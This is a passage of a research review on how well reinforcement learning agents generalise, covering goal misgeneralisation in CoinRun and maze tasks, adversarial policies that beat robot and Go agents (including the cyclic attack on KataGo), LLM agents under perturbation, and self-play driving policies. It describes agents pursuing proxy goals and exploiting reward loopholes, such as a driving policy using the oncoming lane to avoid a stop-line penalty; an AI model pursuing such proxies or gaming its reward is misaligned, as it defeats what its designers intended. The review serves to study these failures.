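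*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) took variety much further with XLand, a space of tasks that combine generated three-dimensional worlds with generated multiplayer games. Agents trained in successive generations, and each new generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, which were also impossible for people. This is strong evidence that an agent can be robust to new tasks in a complex environment. But the worlds, games and other players all varied together, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered, and the held-out tasks came from the same space as the training tasks.

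### A shortcut that survives thousands of levels

A level generator varies only the features its designers chose to vary. In the original CoinRun, the coin is at the right end of every level, so an agent that runs to the right earns as much reward as one that looks for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

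Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a changed environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. The *Amidar* agent that stood still on an altered board failed differently, since it no longer did anything useful.

The later study *CoinRun* (2023) measured the effect with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, only because the coin was often in the way. When the coin was in its usual place, the deeper network in the 2018 study collected it in 98% of new levels after training on only 16,000. Training on a huge number of levels can eliminate the gap for new layouts but still leave a gap of almost 40 points for a moved coin.

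Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure requires diverse training. An agent trained on a few levels memorises moves and gets stuck when anything changes, so it lacks the general skills needed to run competently to the wrong place.

The remedy was to vary the coin's position. Agents became much better at getting the coin in the test when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Even rare exceptions make going to the coin the better policy, because the coin is plainly visible. Exceptions in 2% of cases would not have been enough in the corridor, where the alternative to the lamp was a blurred sign.

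Small exceptions are not always enough, however. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go there. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

Two further experiments show how varied these shortcuts can be:

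- *Keys and chests.* The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful in the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless.
- *Colour and shape.* The agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so it is debatable whether this was a mistake.

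One agent can learn two different shortcuts. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic assigned the highest value to standing by the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

Researchers have since looked for remedies that do not require knowing the shortcut in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the largest *regret*, which is the best possible return in an environment minus the agent's return. According to its theoretical analysis, minimising the largest regret is necessary to prevent goal misgeneralisation under every possible shift, while maximising the worst-case return leaves agents susceptible. If nobody can win a level, such as the street with no grip, the worst-case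 return does not distinguish good agents from bad ones. Regret on that level is zero, so training to minimise regret concentrates on levels where the agent could have done better, such as those with a moved coin.

### Bodies with more joints

Other agents can expose weaknesses that new layouts do not. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied two-player contests between simulated robots. They took existing policies that had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. They then trained an adversary against each one for 20 million steps, without access to the existing policy's network.

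In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversary playing the blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To test whether the adversary's posture caused the falls, the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner by replacing it with a constant.

| | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner observes the blocker's position | 47% | 86% |
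| Runner does not observe it | 78% | about 1% |

The extra information helped the runner against an ordinary opponent but made it lose to one that was lying down. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the losses, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

Gleave and colleagues conclude that victims are easier to attack in environments with more dimensions. They compared two versions of sumo wrestling, one with humanoid robots and one with four-legged "ants". The opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's observation in the humanoid version and 15 in the ant version, where the adversary won much less often.

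This is weak evidence for a general rule about dimensions. The comparison involves only two bodies, which differ in more than their number of joints. A player loses by falling over, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to confuse into falling. Even among the humanoids, one victim fell in 88% of games, but the adversaries trained against the other two won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents did. The experiment with the hidden blocker is cleaner because the body and the game stay the same, but it tests the effect of withholding information rather than the effect of observation size.

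Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%. New adversaries trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runner.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go is far more complex than robot sumo, and the best programs play it much better than any person, but they still have simple weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and each position it examines counts as a *visit*. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

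*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. This "cyclic attack" works even when KataGo uses ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out by hand and beat several superhuman programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) had already found that attacks on Atari agents can also carry over between networks.

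Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack KataGo and KataGo then learned to defend. For the third, they trained a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. The table gives the adversaries' win rates.

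| Defence | Known attack | Newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 97% at 4,096 visits | |
| Practice positions, network of December 2023 | 0% | 91% at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 |
| Practice positions, network of May 2024 | | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Below 5% at 256 visits | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 |

The attack that won 81% of games used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. The transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that play as it does and never expose its weaknesses.

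Most of the new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People can handle all of these variations about equally easily. The defended programs had trained on many examples, but had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than rings in general. Agents trained on only a few hundred CoinRun levels similarly generalise poorly to new levels, although here an adversary chooses the new cases.

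The defences helped somewhat. New adversaries found it harder to win when the program searched more, and they needed more training to do so. We can conclude little about the effect of complexity itself, because nobody made the same comparison with a simpler game. But the results show that an agent with very high nominal performance can still have a large worst-case gap.

### Language models trained to act

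Most of the agents described so far began as networks with random weights and learned everything from their environment. Much of the work since 2025 instead starts from a language model, as Çağatan and Zhao did in their gridworld experiments. The model receives a text description of the state and writes its next action, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct tests of whether success on simple tasks predicts success on complex ones. They used five environments: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with search results (SearchQA), crafting items as in *Minecraft* (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a gridworld (BabyAI). In each, they split the tasks into easy and hard halves according to how well a 7-billion-parameter model did before reinforcement learning.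 They trained the model on one half and tested it on both. The table gives its scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17 | 78 | 81 |
| SearchQA | 10 | 21 | 27 |
| TextCraft | 16 | 47 | 57 |
| ALFWorld | 21 | 90 | 95 |
| BabyAI | 48 | 76 | 78 |

Training only on easy tasks produced between 64% and 94% of the improvement from training on hard ones. This is good evidence for the success inference, but only where the rules, available actions and form of the observations stay the same.

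Xi and colleagues also tested each trained model in the other four environments. On average, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 41 points in the environment where it trained and by 3 points elsewhere. For a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family, the gains were 51 and 3 points. Training in the simple gridworld had inconsistent effects in the more complex online shop, lowering the larger model's score from 29 to 10 but raising the smaller model's from 15 to 28.

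In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments and tested it in the others. Performance in the other environments tended to fall as training went on, but it held up best when the training environment required more planning and its descriptions contained more information. Realism was less important. For example, Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's household chores look much more like laboratory work.

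Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which they added small amounts of irrelevant text to the descriptions during training without changing the task. This consistently improved performance in other environments, probably because the model had to learn to pick out what mattered. This is another case where a richer observation made an agent more robust. The result depends on the added text being irrelevant, since the model could have used text that happened to predict the reward as a new shortcut.

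### More environments instead of more levels

Researchers have also repeated the Procgen experiment with whole environments in place of levels. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 and measured performance on four sets of tasks that require tools. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and on web search the score rose from 7% to 47%. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 and then to 85 improved the results of three models of different sizes, also with diminishing returns.

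More environments usually mean more data as well, but *RLVE* (2025) points out that a single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the amount of data need not be the limit. In its experiments, four models all did better on 50 held-out environments after training on a larger collection of environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments with training on 25,000 real programming problems. The smaller but more varied set led to better results in mathematics, which neither set contained.

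These studies agree with the earlier findings on games, but they mainly report scores on new tasks. A model's training score may rise too, so a higher test score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller robustness gap.

### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining gives a language model a head start that small agents lack. The models that Xi and colleagues used scored above 60 in the gridworld before any reinforcement learning. This head start depends on how the environment is described to the model. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning worked much less well in Sokoban, Sudoku and a puzzle called FrozenLake, where the written states look unlike ordinary text. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' model made no meaningful progress in Sokoban when it received the board as a grid of symbols, but it learned once they gave it the same puzzle as a list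 of each object's coordinates.

When Liu and colleagues first trained their model on expert demonstrations, its performance during later reinforcement learning remained stable in the environments the demonstrations covered but dropped significantly in others. Letting the model reason step by step during training did not always raise its score in the training environment, but it helped preserve its performance in other environments.

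Perturbation tests show more clearly what pretraining does not supply. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal. They changed something that a successful attempt had relied on, such as the location of a file or the behaviour of a tool, and checked that the task was still solvable. The agents did substantially worse. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out the cause and revise their plan. These agents had access to the relevant knowledge, unlike the *Amidar* agent, but did not use it.

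Agents that use graphical interfaces have similar problems. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), disturbances to desktop, web and mobile interfaces reduced the success of every agent tested and made unsafe actions more common. Agents that scored the same on undisturbed interfaces scored very differently on disturbed ones. Giving agents a structured description of the screen did not consistently help, just as object descriptions had only partly helped in Atari games.

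Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, changed users' requests, the available tools and the tools' responses in a controlled environment. Performance fell both for agents trained by reinforcement learning and for agents trained to imitate examples, so the problem is not unique to reinforcement learning. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) used a grid puzzle to study why such agents fail. Some settled too early on a theory about the hidden rules, and some did not update their theory after the rules changed. Others checked so much that they finished fewer puzzles.

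In most of these tests, as with the language models in lava world, the drop in score is not strictly a robustness gap, because the agents' training may not have included the unaltered task. The tests also rarely apply the same change to both a simple and a complex task. Newer benchmarks come closer to making that possible. *StressWeb* (2026) repeats each web task with separate disturbances to what the agent sees, what its actions mean and how reliably they work. *AgentPerturb* (2026) changes one element of a professional or tool-use task at a time while keeping the goal and at least one valid solution.

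### The scaling results side by side

The middle column gives the robustness gap or the closest measure available.

| What increased | What happened to the gap | What confounds the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels in CoinRun, from 100 to 16,000 (Cobbe and colleagues) | Shrank from 33 points to 0.3 with the deeper network | New levels came from the same generator |
| Difficulty of the game, from CoinRun to CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes (Cobbe and colleagues) | No clear trend; the mazes needed the most levels | Length of training, memory and structure of the levels also differed |
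| Objects in negative instructions, from 6 to 100 (Hill and colleagues) | Shrank from 0.60 to 0.13 | Training accuracy also fell, by 0.09 |
| Realism, from a grid to a three-dimensional room (Hill and colleagues) | Shrank from 0.59 to 0.36 | The point of view explains most of the difference |
| Training levels with the coin always at the end, up to 100,000 (*CoinRun*) | Remained large when the coin moved | The agent often hit the coin by accident |
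| Dimensions of the opponent's body, from 15 to 24 (Gleave and colleagues) | Adversaries won more often | Only two bodies, one of them more stable |
| Rounds of adversarial training in Go, up to nine (Tseng and colleagues) | Shrank for known attacks, remained large for new ones | Each new adversary trained against the defended program |
| Difficulty of the test tasks within one environment (Xi and colleagues) | Training on easy tasks gave 64–94% of the gain from training on hard ones | Rules and interface stayed the same, and the model had pretraining |
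| Irrelevant text in the training descriptions (Liu and colleagues) | Performance in other environments improved | One 8-billion-parameter model and four environments |
| Training environments for tool use, from 0 to 1,978 (*Agent-World*) | Test score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%; gap unknown | More environments may also bring training closer to the test tasks |

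## Driving policies tested on new maps, cities and simulators

CARLA's first two towns let researchers train an agent in one town and test it in the other. In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used them to compare a reinforcement learning agent with two other systems. One was a modular pipeline, in which separate programs interpret the camera image, plan a path and control the car. The other was a neural network trained to imitate about 14 hours of human driving. The reinforcement learning agent earned reward for speed and for progress towards its destination, and lost reward for collisions and for driving on the pavement or in the opposite lane. All three systems were allowed to ignore speed limits and traffic lights.

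The table gives the percentage of episodes each system completed in the training town, taken from *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021).

| Task | Average distance | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 200 m | 98 | 95 | 89 |
| One turn | 400 m | 82 | 89 | 34 |
| Any destination in town | 770 m | 80 | 86 | 14 |
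| The same, with cars and pedestrians | 770 m | 77 | 83 | 7 |

The imitating network scored 12 points lower on the hardest task than on the easiest, and the reinforcement learning agent scored 82 points lower. To check that 10 million training steps would be enough, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had trained a copy of the agent to navigate a three-dimensional maze. It scored 65 out of 100, better than the 60 that an earlier agent had reached after 50 million steps. Success in the maze did not predict success in the town, although the algorithm and the number of steps were the same.

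The researchers also tested the agent in the second town and in two kinds of weather not used in training. On the hardest task, these tests could show little about robustness, because the agent completed only 7% of its routes under the training conditions and its success rate could fall by at most 7 percentage points.

The 2021 study reports that its reinforcement learning agent completed every episode of all four 2017 tasks in both towns. New weather could still cause failures. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) describes an agent whose separate network for interpreting camera images had trained in only one town and a few kinds of weather. In unfamiliar weather, this network mistook reflections of the sun on the road for moving obstacles, so the agent braked and never moved again. Braking would have been the right response to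 a real obstacle, so the error was in the agent's vision rather than its driving decisions.

### How GIGAFLOW trains a policy

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy without vision. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, represents traffic as a list of objects and generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, the 12 days of driving in the 2017 experiment would take about three seconds. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, without any human driving data.

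Training combines several kinds of variety:

- *Roads.* The maps are synthetic and come from CARLA. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, describe them as a small family of geometric variations on one road network.
- *Other road users.* Training uses self-play, so the other drivers improve as the policy does.
- *Vehicles.* Each vehicle has its own size and its own steering and acceleration capabilities. The policy receives these capabilities as inputs.
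- *Rewards.* Each driver has its own priorities, through reward conditioning.

In reward conditioning, the reward for one driver is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …,

where each r scores one aspect of driving, such as progress, collisions or comfort. Each driver draws its weights at random at the start of an episode, so careful drivers get practice at avoiding reckless ones. For a test, the researcher simply chooses the weights.

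Sisask and colleagues checked whether this produced differences in behaviour among their own policies in Tartu. They drew the collision weight evenly between 0 and 1, so about a fifth of all pairs of cars should include one with a weight below 0.1, but such cars were involved in 49% of collisions. The weight for leaving the road made a difference only at low values, and above 0.25 all drivers avoided the edge of the road about equally well.

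### GIGAFLOW's results on other benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy zero-shot on several benchmarks, some more familiar to it than others. On three sets of CARLA routes, it achieved driving scores of 93, 99 and 92 out of 100. Because it had trained on CARLA maps, these results mainly test how it handles different physics and traffic, not unfamiliar roads.

GIGAFLOW was tested on new roads in nuPlan, a dataset of driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. On nuPlan's standard closed-loop test, val14, Wu and colleagues list GIGAFLOW at 93.8 out of 100 and PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, at 92.1. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scores only 82, presumably because the simulated traffic behaves differently from the real traffic. A score above 82 therefore doesn't show that a policy drives better than a person.

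In Waymax, which also uses recorded streets, the policy scored 99.16%, slightly more than the recorded human drivers. GIGAFLOW's developers devised this score themselves by combining several measures. Even so, the policy drove well on real road layouts after training only on synthetic roads, which is strong evidence that agents can be robust to new layouts in a complex environment.

### What 3 million kilometres between incidents means

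GIGAFLOW's policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also give this as 17.5 years of continuous driving. Together, the two figures imply an average speed of about 20 kilometres per hour, which is plausible for city traffic.

According to Sisask and colleagues, the distance comes from a long self-play evaluation. The other drivers were copies of the policy, as in training, so the figure measures nominal performance. It shows that the policy rarely fails in traffic like that in training, but doesn't measure a robustness gap.

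Copies of a driving policy can avoid hitting each other by sharing a habit that would be dangerous around other drivers. Sisask and colleagues tested two copies of one of their own policies at 63 junctions where a side road meets a main road. The copies approached each junction on a collision course and never crashed, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. If a human were driving on the main road and the policy on the side road, neither might stop. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to deploying self-play policies.

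GIGAFLOW's policy also performed worse outside self-play. In CARLA, where simple built-in programs control the other cars, it collided with vehicles on two of the three sets of routes.

### Increasing the number of training scenes

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training "maps" from 10 to 50,000 and kept the task the same. This resembles the earlier experiments with game levels. Each map is a nine-second scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Each map supplies the roads and the starting positions and destinations of up to 32 road users, so adding a map adds new traffic as well as a new road layout.

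The policies trained by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. They received 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, whereas the researchers count nine separately tuned reward terms in GIGAFLOW. Training involved no domain randomisation, and the policies in the table used no human driving data. In the test, the policy controlled one car and the IDM controlled the others. A collision counts as "at fault" if the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

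| Training scenes | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Reached the destination safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% | 30% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% | 89% |

The researchers tested on 200 harder-than-usual scenes held out from training. They chose these from 10,000 scenes in the dataset's validation set because the car's path crossed the paths of other road users most often. On ordinary held-out scenes with recorded human traffic, the collision rate for policies trained without human data fell from 25.2% with 10 training scenes to 2% with 50,000.

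The small rise in at-fault collisions between 10,000 and 50,000 scenes is probably noise. Each figure has a standard error of 0.4 points, and the total number of collisions continued to fall. The true uncertainty is larger, because 0.4 points is the standard error for 2,000 independent episodes. The researchers instead ran 200 scenes ten times each, and runs of the same scene are likely to have similar outcomes. Most of the improvement probably came by 1,000 scenes, and going beyond 10,000 probably helped only a little. Agents in Procgen games also needed up to about 10,000 levels.

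This experiment is the clearest evidence that training diversity makes driving policies more robust, because the task, the algorithm and the amount of practice stayed the same. A policy with 63 years of experience in 10 scenes caused a collision in more than 40% of test episodes. The researchers do not report how often each policy crashed in its own training scenes, so the experiment doesn't measure the robustness gap.

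When training scenes were scarce, adding more scenes reduced at-fault collisions much more than adding human data. The researchers trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for choosing actions to which this network gave a low probability. With 10 training scenes, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions from 42.8% to 33.1%. Training on 1,000 scenes without human data reduced them to 5.8%.

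### TerraZero's claims about new cities

Wu and colleagues work mainly at Applied Intuition, which develops the TerraZero simulator, and the results in this part are the company's own. Their method resembles GIGAFLOW's but generates more varied scenes. On each map, the simulator places random combinations of parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks, crossing pedestrians and rule-based drivers. It also varies the vehicles and the reward weights, and hides the destination from 30% of the cars the policy controls.

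The company reports a score of 94.2 on val14, just above GIGAFLOW's 93.8. But GIGAFLOW's result is stronger evidence of robustness to new roads, because its policy trained on synthetic maps, while TerraZero's trained on nuPlan's. On InterPlan, a set of unusual situations such as accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians, TerraZero scored 70.9 and the next best system 63.7. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these situations resemble the ones their simulator generates for training. The policy also takes reward weights and vehicle parameters as inputs, and they set these separately for each benchmark, which adjusts the policy to the test without retraining it.

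In their transfer study, they trained five policies, each on a different source: the Waymo scenes, all four nuPlan cities, the American nuPlan cities, Las Vegas alone, and five synthetic CARLA towns. They then tested each policy on the Waymo scenes and in each nuPlan city. They scored safety and how closely the simulated traffic resembled real traffic, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Lowest average among the five policies | Highest average among the five policies |
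|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| Realism | 0.720 | 0.731 |

The city where a policy was trained made little difference on average, but the city where it was tested mattered far more. The average safety score was 0.54 in Las Vegas and between 0.82 and 0.83 in the other nuPlan cities. Even policies trained in Las Vegas did badly there, which suggests that the low scores come from harder scenes or stricter scoring rather than from unfamiliarity with the city.

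Wu and colleagues conclude that policies have no consistent advantage on their home dataset. The averages support this but hide some differences. On the Waymo scenes, the policy trained there scored 0.745 for realism, while the one trained on nuPlan scored 0.713. The tests also used only about 100 scenes for each combination of policy and place, and in the safety test the other cars repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did.

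A policy trained only in American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, almost the same as the 0.748 of a policy whose training included Singapore. The researchers attribute the similar scores to randomised vehicles and rewards. The form of the observations may matter just as much. The simulator stores the legal direction of travel in the lanes themselves, so a policy that has learned to follow its lane doesn't need a separate rule about left and right. A policy that received camera images would have to work out the direction from road markings and other cars.

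The policy trained in five CARLA towns succeeded despite having fewer maps, while the policies trained on 10 Waymo scenes failed. Each town contains many junctions, and TerraZero starts cars at random places with random destinations and hazards, so five towns can produce a very large number of different situations. The 10 Waymo scenes always began in the same way. The number of maps is therefore a poor measure of training diversity unless one also knows how much varies within each map.

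### From Tartu to CARLA

Sisask and colleagues set out to build a system like GIGAFLOW for eventual use on real roads in Tartu. They trained two policies on a map with 436 kilometres of lanes, then tested them in CARLA, where the roads, physics, other drivers and traffic rules were different. One policy had a memory and used Deep Sets, a simple network for processing lists of objects, while the other used a transformer without a memory.

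The driving score in CARLA is roughly the share of the route the policy completes, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. The table gives this score, with the percentage of the route completed in brackets.

| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 (56) | 29 (84) | 93 (97) |
| LAV | 27 (52) | 17 (80) | 99 (99) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36) | 23 (67) | 92 (99) |

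These results do not show that training on a real city is worse than training on synthetic maps, because GIGAFLOW's policy had trained on CARLA maps, used a network about ten times as large, and had more practice. Its 1.6 billion kilometres of training equal about 9,000 years of driving if its cars averaged 20 kilometres per hour, as they apparently did in the long evaluation. The Deep Sets policy had 630 years of practice and the transformer had 57.

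The policies would have done even worse without the hidden steering and acceleration factors, a form of domain randomisation. In the training simulator, a car turns its wheels exactly as the policy commands, but steering and acceleration in CARLA follow more complicated dynamics. The first policies, trained without these factors, steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues then added the factors to training, which proved crucial.

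The hidden factors probably helped because they forced the policy to correct errors. If a command of 10 degrees sometimes produces 9 and sometimes 11, the policy has to keep checking its position in the lane and steer back. The transformer received only the current state, so it could not work out a car's steering factor from its past movements, but it could still learn to correct its position. These corrections would also help in CARLA, even though its dynamics are not simply 10% stronger or weaker. The researchers do not give scores for policies trained without the factors, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

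### Separating real failures from different rules

A low driving score in a new simulator can mean that the policy drives badly or that the simulator enforces different rules. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings to find out which.

They inspected 110 of the transformer's red-light violations and estimate that 84% came from a difference between the training and CARLA scoring rules. In training, a car loses reward if any part of it is over the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also records a violation if the car has already crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red, so a policy that had learned the training rule perfectly would still break CARLA's rule.

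In the other 16%, the policy drove around the stop line. The line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so a car can avoid the penalty by using the oncoming lane. This is dangerous, but it is a specification problem rather than a robustness failure, because the policy learned it in training, where the reward allows it. The same kind of problem occurred on the gridworld race track, where an agent collected reward without completing laps.

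GIGAFLOW's policy committed almost no red-light violations in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its developers modelled traffic lights and the related reward very similarly to how they did. Either the two setups differed in a way they don't know about, or the mismatch between the rules is not the whole cause.

The other faults also had a mixture of causes:

| Fault in CARLA | What the recordings showed | Main cause |
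|---|---|---|
| Ignoring stop signs (117 cases) | In 62%, there was no other vehicle to give way to; in 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign; in 14%, it did not stop and created danger | Training treated stop signs as "give way" signs |
| Leaving the route (45% of scenarios) | The car often turned the wrong way when stopped vehicles blocked its path | A real failure |
| Getting stuck (17% of scenarios) | The car met an oncoming vehicle while overtaking and neither gave way, or it stopped in a tight turn | A real failure, probably due to unfamiliar drivers and roads |

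Infractions can account for only part of the gap. On the Leaderboard routes, the transformer completed 84% of the distance, so its driving score would be at most 84 even if CARLA imposed no penalties. Penalties therefore account for up to 55 of the 64 points between it and GIGAFLOW. For the Deep Sets policy, which completed only 56%, they account for up to 26 of 63 points, and most of the difference comes from failing to finish routes. Some of the penalties were deserved, since both policies sometimes drove off the road.

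The transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's policy did across the three sets of routes. It had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, who appeared on the road just in front of the car. Its ability to avoid collisions seems to have transferred from Tartu to CARLA better than its ability to follow routes and obey rules.

The transformer collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.4% for GIGAFLOW. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures of their policies in Waymax. In 20% of them, another vehicle had appeared right in front of the car or inside it, which no driver could avoid. Most of the rest were driving errors, such as passing too close to another vehicle or turning away from the edge of the road so sharply that the back of the car hit the edge.

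Some problems appeared without any change of city. On the map of Tartu, the transformer stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When the researchers hid the stop lines at the 63 junctions, the cars' decisions about who should go first changed at only one, so the policy had apparently not learned to use the lines. These are failures of nominal performance by the standards of real traffic, although the policy lost no reward for them.

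### Adding cameras after self-play

All these self-play policies receive exact positions of other road users and a detailed map. Sisask and colleagues consider this a more fundamental limitation than the infractions, because real sensors make errors and cannot detect a pedestrian behind a wall.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) argues that training on images from the start still takes too much computation for self-play. It instead uses a method based on DAgger, in which a network drives and learns from an expert's choices in the situations it reaches. The paper reports that the resulting policy can drive from real-world observations after a small amount of further training for its vision.

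*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from Applied Intuition, separates learning to drive from learning to see. The researchers first train a policy to drive in TerraZero from lists of objects, then freeze it. They next train a vision network on 1.83 million camera images, each paired with a list of the objects in the scene. The network learns to give the frozen policy the same information as the list would, so that the policy chooses the same actions.

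The images came from nuPlan, while the tests used photorealistic reconstructions of scenes from another dataset, nuScenes. Xiong and colleagues report that the policy drove almost as well from images as from lists of objects, and that it matched or outperformed earlier camera-based systems. The comparison with those systems is inexact because the benchmark calculates comfort and time to collision from a planned path. This policy chooses one action at a time without planning a path, so the researchers calculated both measures from the path the car drove.

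## Driving policies tested against unfamiliar traffic

A policy that drives well in a new city can still fail if the drivers there behave in ways that did not occur in training. Tests on new maps and in new simulators usually change the other drivers only incidentally. More recent experiments deliberately change the traffic while keeping the streets, physics and policy the same.

### Why other drivers are a special kind of perturbation

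Other drivers react to the policy's actions. If the policy's car hesitates at a junction, another driver may take the gap or hesitate too, so that neither moves.

Formally, other drivers are part of the transition function. With one other car on the road, the probability of the next state is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where a is the policy's action, b is the other car's action, T describes the physics, μ is the other driver's policy, and the sum runs over all values of b. Changing the traffic changes μ and leaves T alone. In self-play, μ is the policy itself, so training adapts the policy to its own habits.

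Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same moment. One policy has learned that the car on the left goes first, so two copies of it never collide. A second policy, trained separately, has learned that the car on the right goes first, and its copies never collide either. When each policy controls one car, both cars go if the first policy's car is on the left, and both wait if it is on the right.

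With the Tartu policies, for example, the car on the main road often gave way to its copy on the side road. Sisask and colleagues list heavy reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons their policies did worse than GIGAFLOW's.

### How BehaviorBench varies the traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduced BehaviorBench, a benchmark that runs in PufferDrive. The program being tested, called the planner, drives one car. A traffic model controls the other vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements.

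The benchmark has 1,000 random and 1,000 interactive scenarios, all from the validation part of the Waymo dataset. The researchers chose the interactive ones using a score that gives the most weight to the number of road users whose recorded paths cross the car's. The score also includes near-collisions, sharp changes of speed or direction close to other vehicles, nearby traffic and the distance to the destination. The researchers halved it if the car did not need to turn or change lanes.

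There are eight kinds of traffic:

- *IDM* cars follow their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead.
- *Self-play* cars use a policy trained with PPO and a simple reward, which covers only arriving, colliding and leaving the road.
- *Aggressive*, *normal* and *cautious* cars use one reward-conditioned policy with three settings. The collision weight is 0.2 for aggressive cars and 3 for the others.
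- *Mixed* traffic combines those three styles in one scene.
- *SMART* cars use a network that imitates recorded traffic.
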